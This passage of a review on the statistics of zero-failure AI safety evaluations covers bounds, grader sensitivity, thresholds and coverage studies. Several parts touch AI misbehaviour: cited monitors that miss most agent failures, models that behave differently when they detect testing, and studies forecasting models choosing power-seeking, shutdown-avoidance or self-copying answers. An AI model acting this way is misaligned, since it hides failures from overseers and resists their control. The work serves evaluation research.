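This estimate can be negative when the flagged rate is zero. With 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity, it gives a failure rate of −1.3%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports negative values for three of its four corrected rates for film recommendations, where specificity was estimated from three labelled examples. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction is also unstable when the judge is weak, because the denominator is then close to zero.

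An evaluator whose grader flags no failures can avoid these problems by dividing the upper bound on the flagged rate by the grader's sensitivity and ignoring its specificity. False alarms can only raise the flagged rate, so ignoring them can't make the bound too low.

Low sensitivity is the greater danger. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a language-model judge monitoring AI agents that handled customer transactions caught only about 20% of the known patterns of failure. If sensitivity were 20% per prompt, the bound for 520 clean prompts would be 2.9%. The paper concludes that readers cannot use a 0% rate from such a judge to bound the true rate without independent human data. This is correct, because a judge that never flags anything would also report 0%.

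### What validation data a report needs

To support a figure such as 80%, evaluators need a set of outputs that people have independently identified as failures, and a count of how many the grader caught. A small set leaves the figure uncertain. If the grader caught 40 of 50 known failures, its sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 66%. To keep an overall 95% guarantee, an evaluator can allow a 2.5% chance of error each for the model's clean run and the grader. The upper limit on the rate of detected failures is then 0.707%, and the lower limit on the grader's sensitivity is 66.3%. Dividing the first by the second gives an upper bound of 1.1% on the failure rate, instead of 0.72%.

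A perfect validation record also needs an uncertainty bound. A grader that caught all of 20 known failures could still miss up to 13.9% of failures, by the same formula used for a model with no failures in 20 trials. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) allows for this by using a Jeffreys prior instead of treating an observed sensitivity of 100% as exact. With only 48 validation examples for each of two conditions, its interval for the corrected difference between them runs from −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points.

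*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a confidence interval that includes uncertainty about the judge, and a method for dividing labelling effort between true failures and acceptable outputs. When a safety test finds no failures, most of that effort should go to true failures, because sensitivity is the only property of the judge that affects the bound.

When a test finds no failures, the known failures used to check the grader usually have to come from elsewhere. Evaluators must then assume that the grader would catch the tested model's failures as often as it caught those. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) states a similar assumption openly. The study used GPT-5.4 to judge whether two comments on a scientific paper made the same point, and measured a sensitivity of 61 out of 70 and a specificity of 91 out of 94. Its intervals include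 the uncertainty in both figures, but the validation set contained no pairs in which humans had written both comments, and the paper calls the transfer to such pairs plausible but untested. The assumption is harder to defend in a safety test, because a more capable model may fail in subtler ways, and a grader that does well on crude failures could miss all of the subtler ones.

A report should therefore give the number of known failures and the number caught, say which models and prompts produced them, and explain who labelled them. The labellers should not see the grader's verdict first. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the verdict, which makes people more likely to agree with it. Sensitivity must also be measured in the same unit as the data being corrected. *Catching One in Five* measured sensitivity per pattern of failure,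 but its correction needed sensitivity per turn of conversation, so it presents its corrected rates only as illustrations.

Evaluators can also have people read the target model's own answers. In *PresenceBench* (2026), human raters scored all 360 safety cases, found 13 failures and disagreed on one case. Reading only a sample takes less work but gives a looser bound. If people check 100 randomly chosen answers and find no failures, the bound from their work alone is 3.0%.

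### Many harm categories and early stopping

Suppose the 520 prompts cover ten harm categories, with 52 independent prompts in each, and there are no failures in any category. The 95% upper bound for each category is 5.6%. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one of the ten is too low can reach 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of categories, so 0.005 replaces 0.05 in the exact formula. This raises each bound to 9.7%, and all ten bounds then hold together with at least 95% confidence. The bound of 0.57% on the average rate over all 520 prompts needs no correction, because it is a single claim.

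Comparisons between models or settings need a similar adjustment. In *PresenceBench*, 6 of 72 cases failed when the model followed a particular set of response policies, and 1 of 72 failed without them. If the policies had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise with probability 0.116. A Holm correction, which is less strict than Bonferroni, raises this p-value to 0.579, and the researchers do not claim that the policies reduce safety. Evaluators should list the comparisons they count, because the size of the correction depends on how many there are.

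Stopping early makes a bound less reliable when the decision to stop depends on the results. Suppose evaluators plan to stop after 100 prompts if there are no failures, and otherwise to continue to 520. This gives them two chances to publish a bound that is too low, so the total chance of error can exceed 5%. They can correct for this by allowing a 2.5% chance of error at each stopping point, which raises the bound for 100 prompts with no failures from 3.0% to 3.6%. Sequential tests correct for this more efficiently when there are many stopping points.

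No such correction works if evaluators restart the test after each failure. A model that fails 1% of the time will eventually produce 300 clean answers in a row, after about 1,900 trials on average. If evaluators published only that run and left out the earlier failures, the formula would give an upper bound just under 1%.

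## When a clean result supports a claim of absence

An upper bound supports a claim of absence only when evaluators compare it with a threshold, the highest failure rate they would accept. After no failures in 520 independent prompts, the bound is 0.57%, so a developer can claim a rate below 1% but not a rate below 0.1%. Whether a model with a rate below 1% is safe enough to release depends on how much harm each failure does and how closely the test resembles real use.

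### Testing against a threshold

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) treats a claim of absence as a one-sided hypothesis test. Evaluators assume that the model's true rate is at or above a threshold p₀, and reject that assumption only if the results would be unlikely if it were true. After a run with no failures, the calculation is the same as for the exact 95% bound, so evaluators can claim a rate below p₀ if that bound is at or below p₀.

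The starting assumption puts the burden of proof on the developer. If evaluators instead assumed that the model was safe and looked for evidence against it, a developer could pass by running ten prompts, which would rarely reveal a problem. Under Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's version, a small test can't support a strong claim. Even a perfect run on 40 tasks leaves an upper bound of 7.2%, so a test of that size can't establish a rate below 1%.

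Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their test to published data and report that several widely cited evaluations had too little statistical power for the thresholds their policy claims implied. Their abstract doesn't identify the evaluations or the thresholds, so readers can't check this finding from the abstract alone. The website of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, lists the work but doesn't specify whether it belongs to the main conference or a workshop.

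Evaluators need to fix the threshold before they see the results. Otherwise a developer could run 60 clean trials and then claim that 5% had been the target from the start. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* fixed its 20% tolerance and its unit of counting in advance, then compared the tolerance with a bound of 13.9%. With 20 components, a single false alarm would have raised the bound to 21.6% and failed the test. The protocol also judges safety separately, so good results elsewhere cannot offset a safety failure. The paper describes 20% as a tolerance for one experiment, not as a general standard.

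### Planning the number of trials

Evaluators can calculate how many trials a test needs before running it by solving the exact-bound equation, (1 − p₀)^n = 0.05, for n. They need 299 trials with no failures to claim a failure rate below 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%. Of the eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed, seven have at least 299 items, but the largest has 2,100, so none is large enough for a threshold of 0.1%.

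These are the smallest tests that could support the claim, and a model well below the threshold may still fail them. The power of a test is the chance that it supports the claim when the claim is true. If the threshold is 1%, a model with a true rate of 0.5% still has a 78% chance of at least one failure in 299 trials. Evaluators can increase the power by planning a larger test that allows a few failures. The table shows three plans for the same threshold, each with at most a 5% chance of passing a model at or above it.

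| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% | 46% |

The evaluators must choose a row in advance, because extending the test after a failure would give them a second chance to pass an unsafe model. A plan that allows failures makes sense only when an occasional failure is tolerable, which is true of mildly offensive answers but not of help with a nerve agent.

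Supporting a claim that a new model is safer than an old one takes far more trials than supporting a claim about one model. Kaur calculates that evaluators need about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%. With 520 prompts per model, the chance is 22.6%.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also adjust for testing several capabilities at once, using the Bonferroni correction and the less strict Simes correction. Whether a developer needs an adjustment depends on the claim. With ten capabilities and a threshold of 1%, Bonferroni raises the requirement from 299 to 528 clean trials for each. A developer needs the larger number if it will publish a separate claim for every capability that passes. If it will claim only that all ten are below 1%, and only when all ten pass, 299 trials each are enough. That claim is false only if at least one capability is at or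 above the threshold, and that capability has at most a 5% chance of passing its own test.

### Stopping early

With a sequential test, evaluators can check results as they arrive and stop early without losing the 95% guarantee. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test from the 1940s, which compares the threshold with a lower rate that the evaluators hope is closer to the true rate.

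Suppose the threshold is a 1% failure rate and the hoped-for rate is 0.1%. The evaluators start with a score of 1. After each trial, they multiply it by the probability of the outcome at the 0.1% rate divided by its probability at the 1% rate. A pass multiplies the score by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and a failure multiplies it by 0.1. In a simple version of the test, they claim absence as soon as the score reaches 20. Wald's full version also stops and rejects the claim if the score falls low enough.

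*Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026), a paper on tests such as clinical trials, explains why this works. If the model's true rate is 1%, the score's expected value stays at 1, because the losses from failures balance the gains from passes. A score that can't go below zero and has an expected value of 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The evaluators can therefore check the score after every trial and still pass an unsafe model no more than 5% of the time.

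Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that when the capability is truly absent, their sequential procedure needs up to 40% fewer trials on average than a fixed test with the same error rates. The procedure doesn't shorten a run with no failures. In the example, a clean run reaches a score of 20 after 332 trials, while the smallest fixed test takes 299. The procedure saves trials when a safe model has an unlucky failure, which sets the score back by about 254 passes but doesn't end the test. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% reaches 20 after about 445 trials on average, while a fixed test that passes 97% of such models takes 628.

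### Choosing the threshold and the error rate

No statistical method can determine which failure rate is acceptable. A rate that is harmless in one setting can make a safeguard useless in another. If a safeguard fails 1% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through. At a failure rate of 0.01%, the chance is 1%.

Thresholds for dangerous capabilities are even harder to express as a rate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that these thresholds can be abstract and that evaluators test proxies for them. For example, evaluators can't ethically check whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with a model's help, but they can check whether the model helps the amateur pass a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen. A claim that the model answers fewer than 10% of such questions correctly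 may be sound, but someone still has to argue that a 10% score corresponds to an acceptable real-world risk.

The 5% error rate is also a choice. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) criticises medical researchers for fixing it at 5% by convention, on the grounds that an error should be less acceptable when more welfare is at stake. This criticism applies at least as strongly to tests for catastrophic capabilities. If the run is clean, a stricter confidence level requires fairly few extra trials. A threshold of 1% takes 299 trials at the 95% level and 459 at the 99% level, whereas lowering the threshold adds many more.

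### How far a result should change a reader's mind

Kaur replaces the yes-or-no test with the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a result favours one failure rate over another. The ratio is the probability of the result at one rate divided by its probability at the other. Multiplying a reader's earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose a model's failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, and it has no failures in 520 prompts. The probability of this result is 0.54% at the higher rate and 7.4% at the lower rate, so the result favours the lower rate by a factor of 13.7. A reader who started with even odds should now give the higher rate a probability of about 7%. If the two rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result has probabilities of 59% and 77%. The factor is then only 1.3, and the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 44%.

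The table extends the comparison to other rates and adds the case of a single failure.

| Rates compared | Failures expected at the higher rate | No failures in 520 | One failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | 5.2 | favours lower rate by 13.7 | favours lower rate by 6.8 |
| 0.2% or 0.1% | 1.0 | favours lower rate by 1.7 | favours higher rate by 1.2 |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | 0.5 | favours lower rate by 1.3 | favours higher rate by 1.5 |
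| 0.01% or 0.005% | 0.05 | favours lower rate by 1.03 | favours higher rate by 1.95 |

Kaur concludes that a clean run is stronger evidence than a single failure when failures are common, and weaker when they are rare. For 520 prompts, the two are equally strong when the higher rate is about 0.13%. The arithmetic is correct, but the top row is easy to misread. At a rate of 1%, evaluators should expect about five failures, so seeing only one also counts in the model's favor. The higher rate must fall in a narrow range, between about 0.13% and 0.27%, for a single failure to count against the model and still be weaker evidence than a clean run.

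The comparison also depends on Kaur's assumption that the safer rate is half the higher one. If the two candidate rates were 1% and one in a million, a single failure in 520 prompts would favour the higher rate by a factor of 54. The harm rates are assumptions too. The paper is a preprint from the research group of APIsec, a security company, and Kaur calls the rates "defensible rather than authoritative". Readers can put their own rates into the formula, so the method is more useful than any particular figure in the paper.

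Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of an evaluation as the largest factor by which one result could shift the odds within a fixed testing budget. For any rate below about 1 in 72,000, a clean run on 100,000 fixed prompts shifts the odds between that rate and half that rate by less than a factor of two. Kaur argues that for harms this rare, developers should stop building larger benchmarks and use other kinds of evidence.

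The factor a decision requires depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Kaur's example, a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. Starting from even odds, the regulator needs a factor of 100 in favour of the lower rate. That takes 915 clean prompts when the candidate rates are 1% and 0.5%, and 92,097 when they are 0.01% and 0.005%.

Skilled attackers can provide the same evidence with far fewer trials. In another of Kaur's hypothetical examples, a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed campaign is therefore nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with a dangerous one. Fixed prompts would need about 4,400 trials to provide the same evidence at rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. But if the campaign also reports success against 85% of acceptable models, perhaps because the scoring rule flags harmless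 answers, the factor drops from nine to 1.5. Evaluators therefore need to test their attack on an acceptable model as well as on a positive control.

### Very low failure rates in software

Engineers who test aircraft software have faced the same problem. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that must have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, a single copy at that limit would run for over a million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years.

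Finding and fixing faults during testing doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli extended the trend in failure rates from an earlier debugging experiment and estimated that one program would need 23 faults removed to meet the target, and that finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that frequent faults appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves reliability less. In their data from a command and control system, nearly twelve times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold.

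Littlewood and Strigini also warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, so engineers can't simply carry over the record from before the repair. AI developers have a similar problem when they retrain a model after finding a failure, because retraining may change answers to many other prompts and the earlier clean trials were run on a different model.

Language models are easier to test than flight software in some ways, because developers can run many copies in parallel and each answer takes seconds. Automated tests can therefore reach a threshold of 0.01%. A threshold of one in a billion would take about three billion independent prompts, and the main obstacle would be writing prompts that aren't rewordings of each other and grading the answers. Butler and Finelli noted a similar limit in their field, where checking an output often took much longer than producing it.

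Kaur reasonably advises using other evidence for rare harms, but the history of software suggests that such evidence may not be enough. Littlewood and Strigini examined several alternatives, including models of a system's structure and arguments from good engineering practice. They found that combining these with test results let engineers demonstrate higher reliability, but not as high as the most critical systems required.

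Evaluators can learn more from each trial by testing risky situations more often than they occur in real operation. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, by the industrial certification company DNV, describes how the company does this for vehicles and drones. A statistical model first predicts which situations are likely to cause failures. Evaluators then run many tests of those situations and weight each result to reflect how common the situation is in real operation. If a risky situation makes up 0.1% of real driving but half of the tests, each failure in it counts as 1/500 of a failure. DNV reports that this method gave tighter bounds than ordinary random testing in simulations of a car following another vehicle and a drone holding its height.

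The weights require a model of normal operation. Engineers can build one for the distance and speed of two cars, but nobody has a comparable model of everything people might ask a chatbot. DNV acknowledges that its guarantee depends on such assumptions and asks for them to be stated.

### When test prompts differ from real use

The main objection to publishing a bound is that it may give a false impression of precision. The formula treats the test prompts as a random sample, but benchmark prompts are not a random sample of what people ask. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) accepts that a model's score on some questions in a standard set predicts its score on the others. Real tasks don't come from a standard set, and the paper warns that a model may do much better on them than in a controlled evaluation. A reader who sees "below 0.57%" may take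 it as the risk of using the model, when the figure applies only to prompts like those in the test.

Kaur shows that the gap between failure rates in testing and in real use can be arbitrarily large. Suppose a model fails only on requests in a language that the test omits, but always fails on those. It would pass 30,000 English prompts, giving an upper bound of 0.01% on its failure rate, yet fail almost every time in a country where people use that language. Without some assumption linking the test to real use, a clean run puts no limit on the failure rate after release.

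Kaur also used two measures of text similarity to compare AdvBench and HarmBench, another public set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This shows that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary conversation, though their designers never meant them to. They may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

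Attackers look for the few prompts with a high failure rate rather than choosing prompts at random. Once someone publishes such a prompt, a low average failure rate on a benchmark is weak evidence that the risk is low.

The usual reply is to state the bound as conditional on the test. A developer could write "0 failures in 520 AdvBench prompts, in English, one message each; upper bound 0.57% for prompts of this kind". This is more honest than an unqualified figure, but AdvBench is a fixed list, not a random draw from a larger pool, so it isn't clear which other prompts are "of this kind". Evaluators can fix this by defining a large pool first and drawing the test prompts from it at random. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same requirement for software. To predict reliability in use, test cases must be statistically representative of the inputs the software will receive, and a result from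 one environment doesn't carry over to another.

A well-defined conditional bound doesn't justify a release on its own, because the decision concerns real use. The developer also has to defend applying the test result to real use, and can quantify part of that argument. If no kind of request is more than ten times as common in real use as in the test, the failure rate in real use is at most ten times the rate in the test, so a bound of 0.57% becomes 5.7%. If 5% of real requests are of kinds the test left out, the bound on overall use can't be lower than 5% without further evidence, however many prompts the evaluators run.

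For ordinary requests, a developer can make test prompts more representative of real use by drawing them from records of how people used an earlier model. This works less well for misuse, which is rarer in the records and changes as attackers learn. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, and running more trials doesn't correct for this.

Given this objection, a report should still include the bound but not present it as a measure of real-world risk. A report that gives only "0%" relies on the same unrepresentative prompts and also leaves out how few of them there were. The bound is most useful for rejecting poorly supported claims. A developer with 0 failures in 30 trials can't rule out a failure rate of 9% even on its own test prompts, so the result can't support a claim that the rate is less than 1% in real use.

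Developers can also allow for an imperfect link by requiring a margin. *Safety Cases* (2024), which sets out how developers might argue that a system is safe, says an argument from inability needs a large safety margin, because users may later make a model more capable by adding tools or software around it. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, considers such an argument good evidence for systems with low enough capabilities, but says confidence in it should fall as results approach the threshold. By that standard, a score of zero gives little support to a claim of absence if the model completed every step of a dangerous task except the last.

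## Experiments on interval accuracy and elicitation effort

A bound below the threshold supports a claim of absence only if the method used to calculate it is accurate and the evaluators tried hard enough to find failures. Researchers have studied both conditions in experiments.

When trials are independent, the exact bound's guarantee follows from the binomial distribution, so researchers do not need to test it by experiment. They check other methods by choosing a true rate, simulating thousands of evaluations from it and counting how often the method's interval contains that rate. This share is called coverage, and it should be 95% for a 95% interval.

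### Simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated small evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0% and 100%, then generated 200 sets of results for each rate and size, or 80,000 in total. They repeated the experiment five times, and the results barely changed.

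The usual method adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, so they missed it 1.5 times as often as they should have. Bootstrap intervals also contained the true rate too rarely. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior came close to 95% at every sample size, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend these two. They advise against the exact interval because it is wider than necessary.

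The same problems appeared in real results. On a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question mathematics competition, the usual method gave some models an interval of zero width and others an interval that extended below 0% or above 100%.

The main simulation favours the Bayesian interval because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the interval uses as its prior. Under that condition, a 95% credible interval must have 95% coverage on average. When they used distributions that didn't match the prior, the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small evaluations, but this improved quickly with more questions.

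*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reaches a similar view from a different starting point. It presents evalstats, a frequentist toolkit for small evaluations, but acknowledges that one of its own recommendations is evidence for Bayesian methods. It also raises the question of whether people would still ignore the uncertainty when making decisions even if the intervals were accurate, which no coverage simulation can answer.

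Bowyer and colleagues did not test very low rates separately. In the runs where they fixed the true success rate, they used 50%, 80% and 95%. A 95% success rate means a 5% failure rate, which is far above the rates that matter in most safety tests. The random draws included lower rates, but only about one in 100 fell below 1%, so readers can learn almost nothing about very low rates from the averages.

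### Coverage at failure rates below 5%

The binomial distribution gives the coverage at lower failure rates without a simulation. The table shows how often each method's 95% interval would contain the true failure rate in a test of 100 independent trials.

| Method | True rate 5% | True rate 1% | True rate 0.1% | True rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual standard error, two-sided | 87.7% | 63.3% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
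| Wilson, two-sided | 96.6% | 92.1% | 90.5% | 99.0% |
| Exact, two-sided | 98.3% | 98.2% | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior, two-sided | 96.6% | 92.1% | 90.5% | 0% |
| Exact, one-sided upper bound | 96.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The usual method performs far worse here than in the simulation. When the true failure rate is 0.1%, about 90% of tests have no failures, and each of those gives an interval of "0% ± 0%", which excludes the true rate.

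The Bayesian interval has 0% coverage in the last column because the sample code from Bowyer and colleagues cuts 2.5% of the probability from each end of the distribution. After 0 failures in 100 trials, the interval runs from 0.025% to 3.6%, so it excludes every rate below 0.025%. A reader could take the lower limit as evidence that the model fails at least once in 4,000 trials, even though the test found no failures. The lower limit comes entirely from the prior and the decision to cut both ends.

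Evaluators can avoid this by reporting only an upper bound. With the uniform prior, the 95% upper bound for the same result is 2.9%. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals also miss a true rate of 1% or 0.1% more often than they should, but whenever they miss, they lie above the true rate and so overstate the danger. Both recommended methods are therefore reasonable for safety tests, as long as nobody treats the Bayesian lower limit as a finding.

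Comparisons between two models have the same weakness. If neither model has any failures, the usual method gives a difference of "0% ± 0%", however few trials the evaluators ran. Bowyer and colleagues found that Bayesian intervals had accurate coverage for differences between models in small tests. Fisher's exact method, which compares the odds of success, can give an infinitely wide interval when one of the counts is zero. It did so in 43.5% of comparisons with three questions per model and 1.9% with 100.

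### Models for related questions

In a second simulation, Bowyer and colleagues grouped the questions so that a model's results within a group were correlated. Only intervals from a Bayesian model that included the grouping had accurate coverage at all test sizes. Intervals based on the usual cluster-adjusted standard errors still had too little coverage in small tests.

This Bayesian model also works for a zero count, but the upper bound depends heavily on its assumptions about correlation. Bowyer and colleagues' settings imply a typical correlation of about 0.6 between questions in the same group. For 520 clean prompts in 52 families of ten, their model gives an upper bound of about 3.4%, compared with 0.82% for a correlation of 0.1. Evaluators who use this model therefore need to publish its priors.

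*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two quantities that an interval could cover: benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on the exact questions in a test, and generalized accuracy, which is its performance on all questions similar to those in the test.

Keller and colleagues compared methods using simulated data and the results of 22 leading models on three public tests: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning), and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages). According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, the usual standard error gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. The intervals are valid for generalized accuracy, but evaluators can narrow them by running each question more times. Some pairs of models differed significantly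 in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Keller and colleagues narrowed the intervals further with generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each question together. The method also separates variation between questions from variation between repeated attempts at the same question. On two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a group of AI models averaged about 83%. On one task, they answered each question consistently but did well on some questions and badly on others. On the other, their answers to the same question varied more, and their results differed less between questions. An evaluator needs more questions for the first task and more attempts per question for the second.

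Scores of 83% are far from zero, and NIST's summary reports no test of rates near zero, which are difficult for this method to handle. The method usually measures ability as the logarithm of the odds of success, which is minus infinity when the success rate is 0%. If an AI model never succeeds, ordinary fitting gives no finite estimate of its ability, so the evaluator has to add a prior or use another method for the bound.

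*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes UK AISI's framework, which adds priors to the same family of statistical models. The framework represents evaluation data as a hierarchy, with repeated attempts inside questions, questions inside subject areas and subject areas inside broader domains. Results in one part of the hierarchy influence estimates in another, so a low score on one reasoning test lowers the estimate for a related one. Luettgau and colleagues say this keeps estimates stable with fewer than 20 data points.

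Sharing information in this way could lower or raise the bound after a zero count. Suppose a model has no failures in nine harm categories with 100 prompts each, and none in a tenth with only five prompts. On its own, the tenth category has an upper bound of 45%. A hierarchical model would lower that bound considerably, because the other nine categories suggest that failures are rare. This adjustment is sensible if the categories are alike, but it could hide a weakness if the tenth covers a subject on which the developer did no safety training.

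Luettgau and colleagues argue for HiBayES as a method for small samples in general, and their main example uses a 25% threshold. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, which applies the framework to two question-answering settings and one test of AI agents, also reports no zero-count result in its abstract. It compared four methods and found that hierarchical Bayesian models gave the most stable estimates on the agent test. When the amount of data changed, their estimates of the effect of reasoning moved a quarter as much as those from a cluster bootstrap. A strong prior can also keep an estimate from moving, so stable estimates aren't necessarily accurate.

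### Repeated answers to the same prompts

Broadwater tested whether a few answers per prompt are enough to measure a model's safety reliably. The test used 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories in AIR-Bench, and four models: GPT-4o, GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. Each model first answered every prompt three times, then 100 times in a separate run. Both runs used a temperature of zero, which makes a model's output least random. GPT-4o mini graded the answers.

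In the three-answer run, Gemma and GPT-OSS looked almost equally safe, scoring 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. In the 100-answer run, 19.5% of Gemma's answers and 7.8% of GPT-OSS's answers counted as failures. For all four models, the share of prompts with no failures was lower in the longer run. Broadwater concludes that testing with few answers hides failures that would appear in sustained use.

Longer runs find more prompts that sometimes fail, but the number of answers can't explain the change in the overall scores. At the same temperature, the expected failure rate is the same for three answers as for 100, and the extra answers only make the estimate more precise. Broadwater's scoring rule gives 1 point for a safe answer, half a point for one that fails to refuse clearly and nothing for any other failure. Applying this rule to the 100-answer run gives about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS,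 well below the scores from the three-answer run. Something besides the number of answers probably differed between the runs, which also weakens the comparison of prompts with no failures. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* is better evidence that longer runs find more prompts that sometimes fail, because the overall failure rate in that study stayed almost the same.

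Broadwater's results also show how much a failure rate depends on the definition of failure. Most of Gemma's failures were answers that didn't clearly refuse a harmful request, and most of GPT-OSS's were incoherent text. If only harmful answers count, the rates fall to 5.4% for Gemma and 1.3% for GPT-OSS. Gemma then fails about four times as often as GPT-OSS, compared with 2.5 times under the broader definition.

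The effect of temperature varied too. In a preliminary test, Gemma's failure rate rose from 5.5% at a temperature of zero to 7.6% at the highest setting. In the main test, GPT-OSS's failure rate fell from about 8% to about 3% as the temperature rose to 0.8. Evaluators can't assume that a higher temperature makes a test harder, so a report of zero failures should state the temperature used.

Collecting more answers per prompt can be inexpensive when the answers are short and the grader is cheap. Under those conditions, Broadwater estimates that testing 225 prompts would cost about $0.06 per model with three answers per prompt and $0.95 with 50. But Luettgau and colleagues note that a single task in some agent tests can cost hundreds of dollars.

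### Forecasting rare failures from smaller tests

A developer may test 1,000 queries before releasing a model that will receive millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which failures would first appear at the larger scale. Their method uses each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that the model refuses in testing may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million.

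Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so Jones and colleagues forecast how the highest value grows as the number of queries increases. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Their forecast has the form:

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−β)

They estimate C and β from the ten highest probabilities in the test. For example, suppose one query in 100 has a probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. The left side of the formula then falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, when n increases tenfold. If it keeps falling at that rate, one query in 100,000 will have a probability above 1.7%. An attacker who found that query could expect a harmful answer within about 60 attempts.

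Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used two Claude models and the base versions of both, which had not had safety training. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, then measured it. Forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the probabilities. When they used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

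Across all of these tests, forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average. Since 72% of them were within a factor of ten, the others must typically have missed by a factor of thousands. Most of these errors involved tiny probabilities, and in percentage points the average error was less than two.

In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer, which is quick but misses other harmful answers. In a more realistic test, they sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries. They correctly forecast 75% of the time whether any query would have an elicitation probability above 50%.

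Jones and colleagues also tested misaligned behaviour, using multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's own data elsewhere. They varied the system prompt and used a smaller test to forecast the probability that the model would choose the misaligned answer under the worst prompt. The forecasts were off by five percentage points on average, and by 14 when no prompt in the smaller test had raised that probability above 50%. They caution that a model's answers to such questions may not reflect its behaviour in open-ended work.

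This method gets more information from a clean test than a count of harmful answers does. A developer whose model gives no harmful answers to 1,000 queries knows only that the average failure rate is probably below 0.3%. The elicitation probabilities could show that some of those queries were close to producing a harmful answer. However, the method needs at least ten queries with a measurable probability. In the more realistic test, Jones and colleagues increased the number of answers per query to 500 when fewer than ten queries had produced any harmful answers. If every answer is safe, evaluators have nothing to extrapolate from unless they can read the model's probabilities directly.

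The result is also a forecast rather than a bound, and it has no confidence level. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work. They assume later queries resemble those in the test, which may be false if attackers change their approach after seeing how the model responds.

### How the budget limits a zero

How evaluators spend a fixed budget can determine whether they find a failure. Jones and colleagues compared two models that write test queries automatically. One wrote better queries, but the researchers assumed that each of its queries cost 10 to 100 times as much. In some cases, a larger set of cheaper queries found a higher elicitation probability than a smaller set of expensive ones. Across 223 combinations of cost and budget, the researchers' forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often.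 When the two options' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

Two teams with the same budget could therefore get different results, and neither could easily know in advance which approach was better. A report that gives only the total cost or number of queries doesn't let readers judge how thorough the search was.

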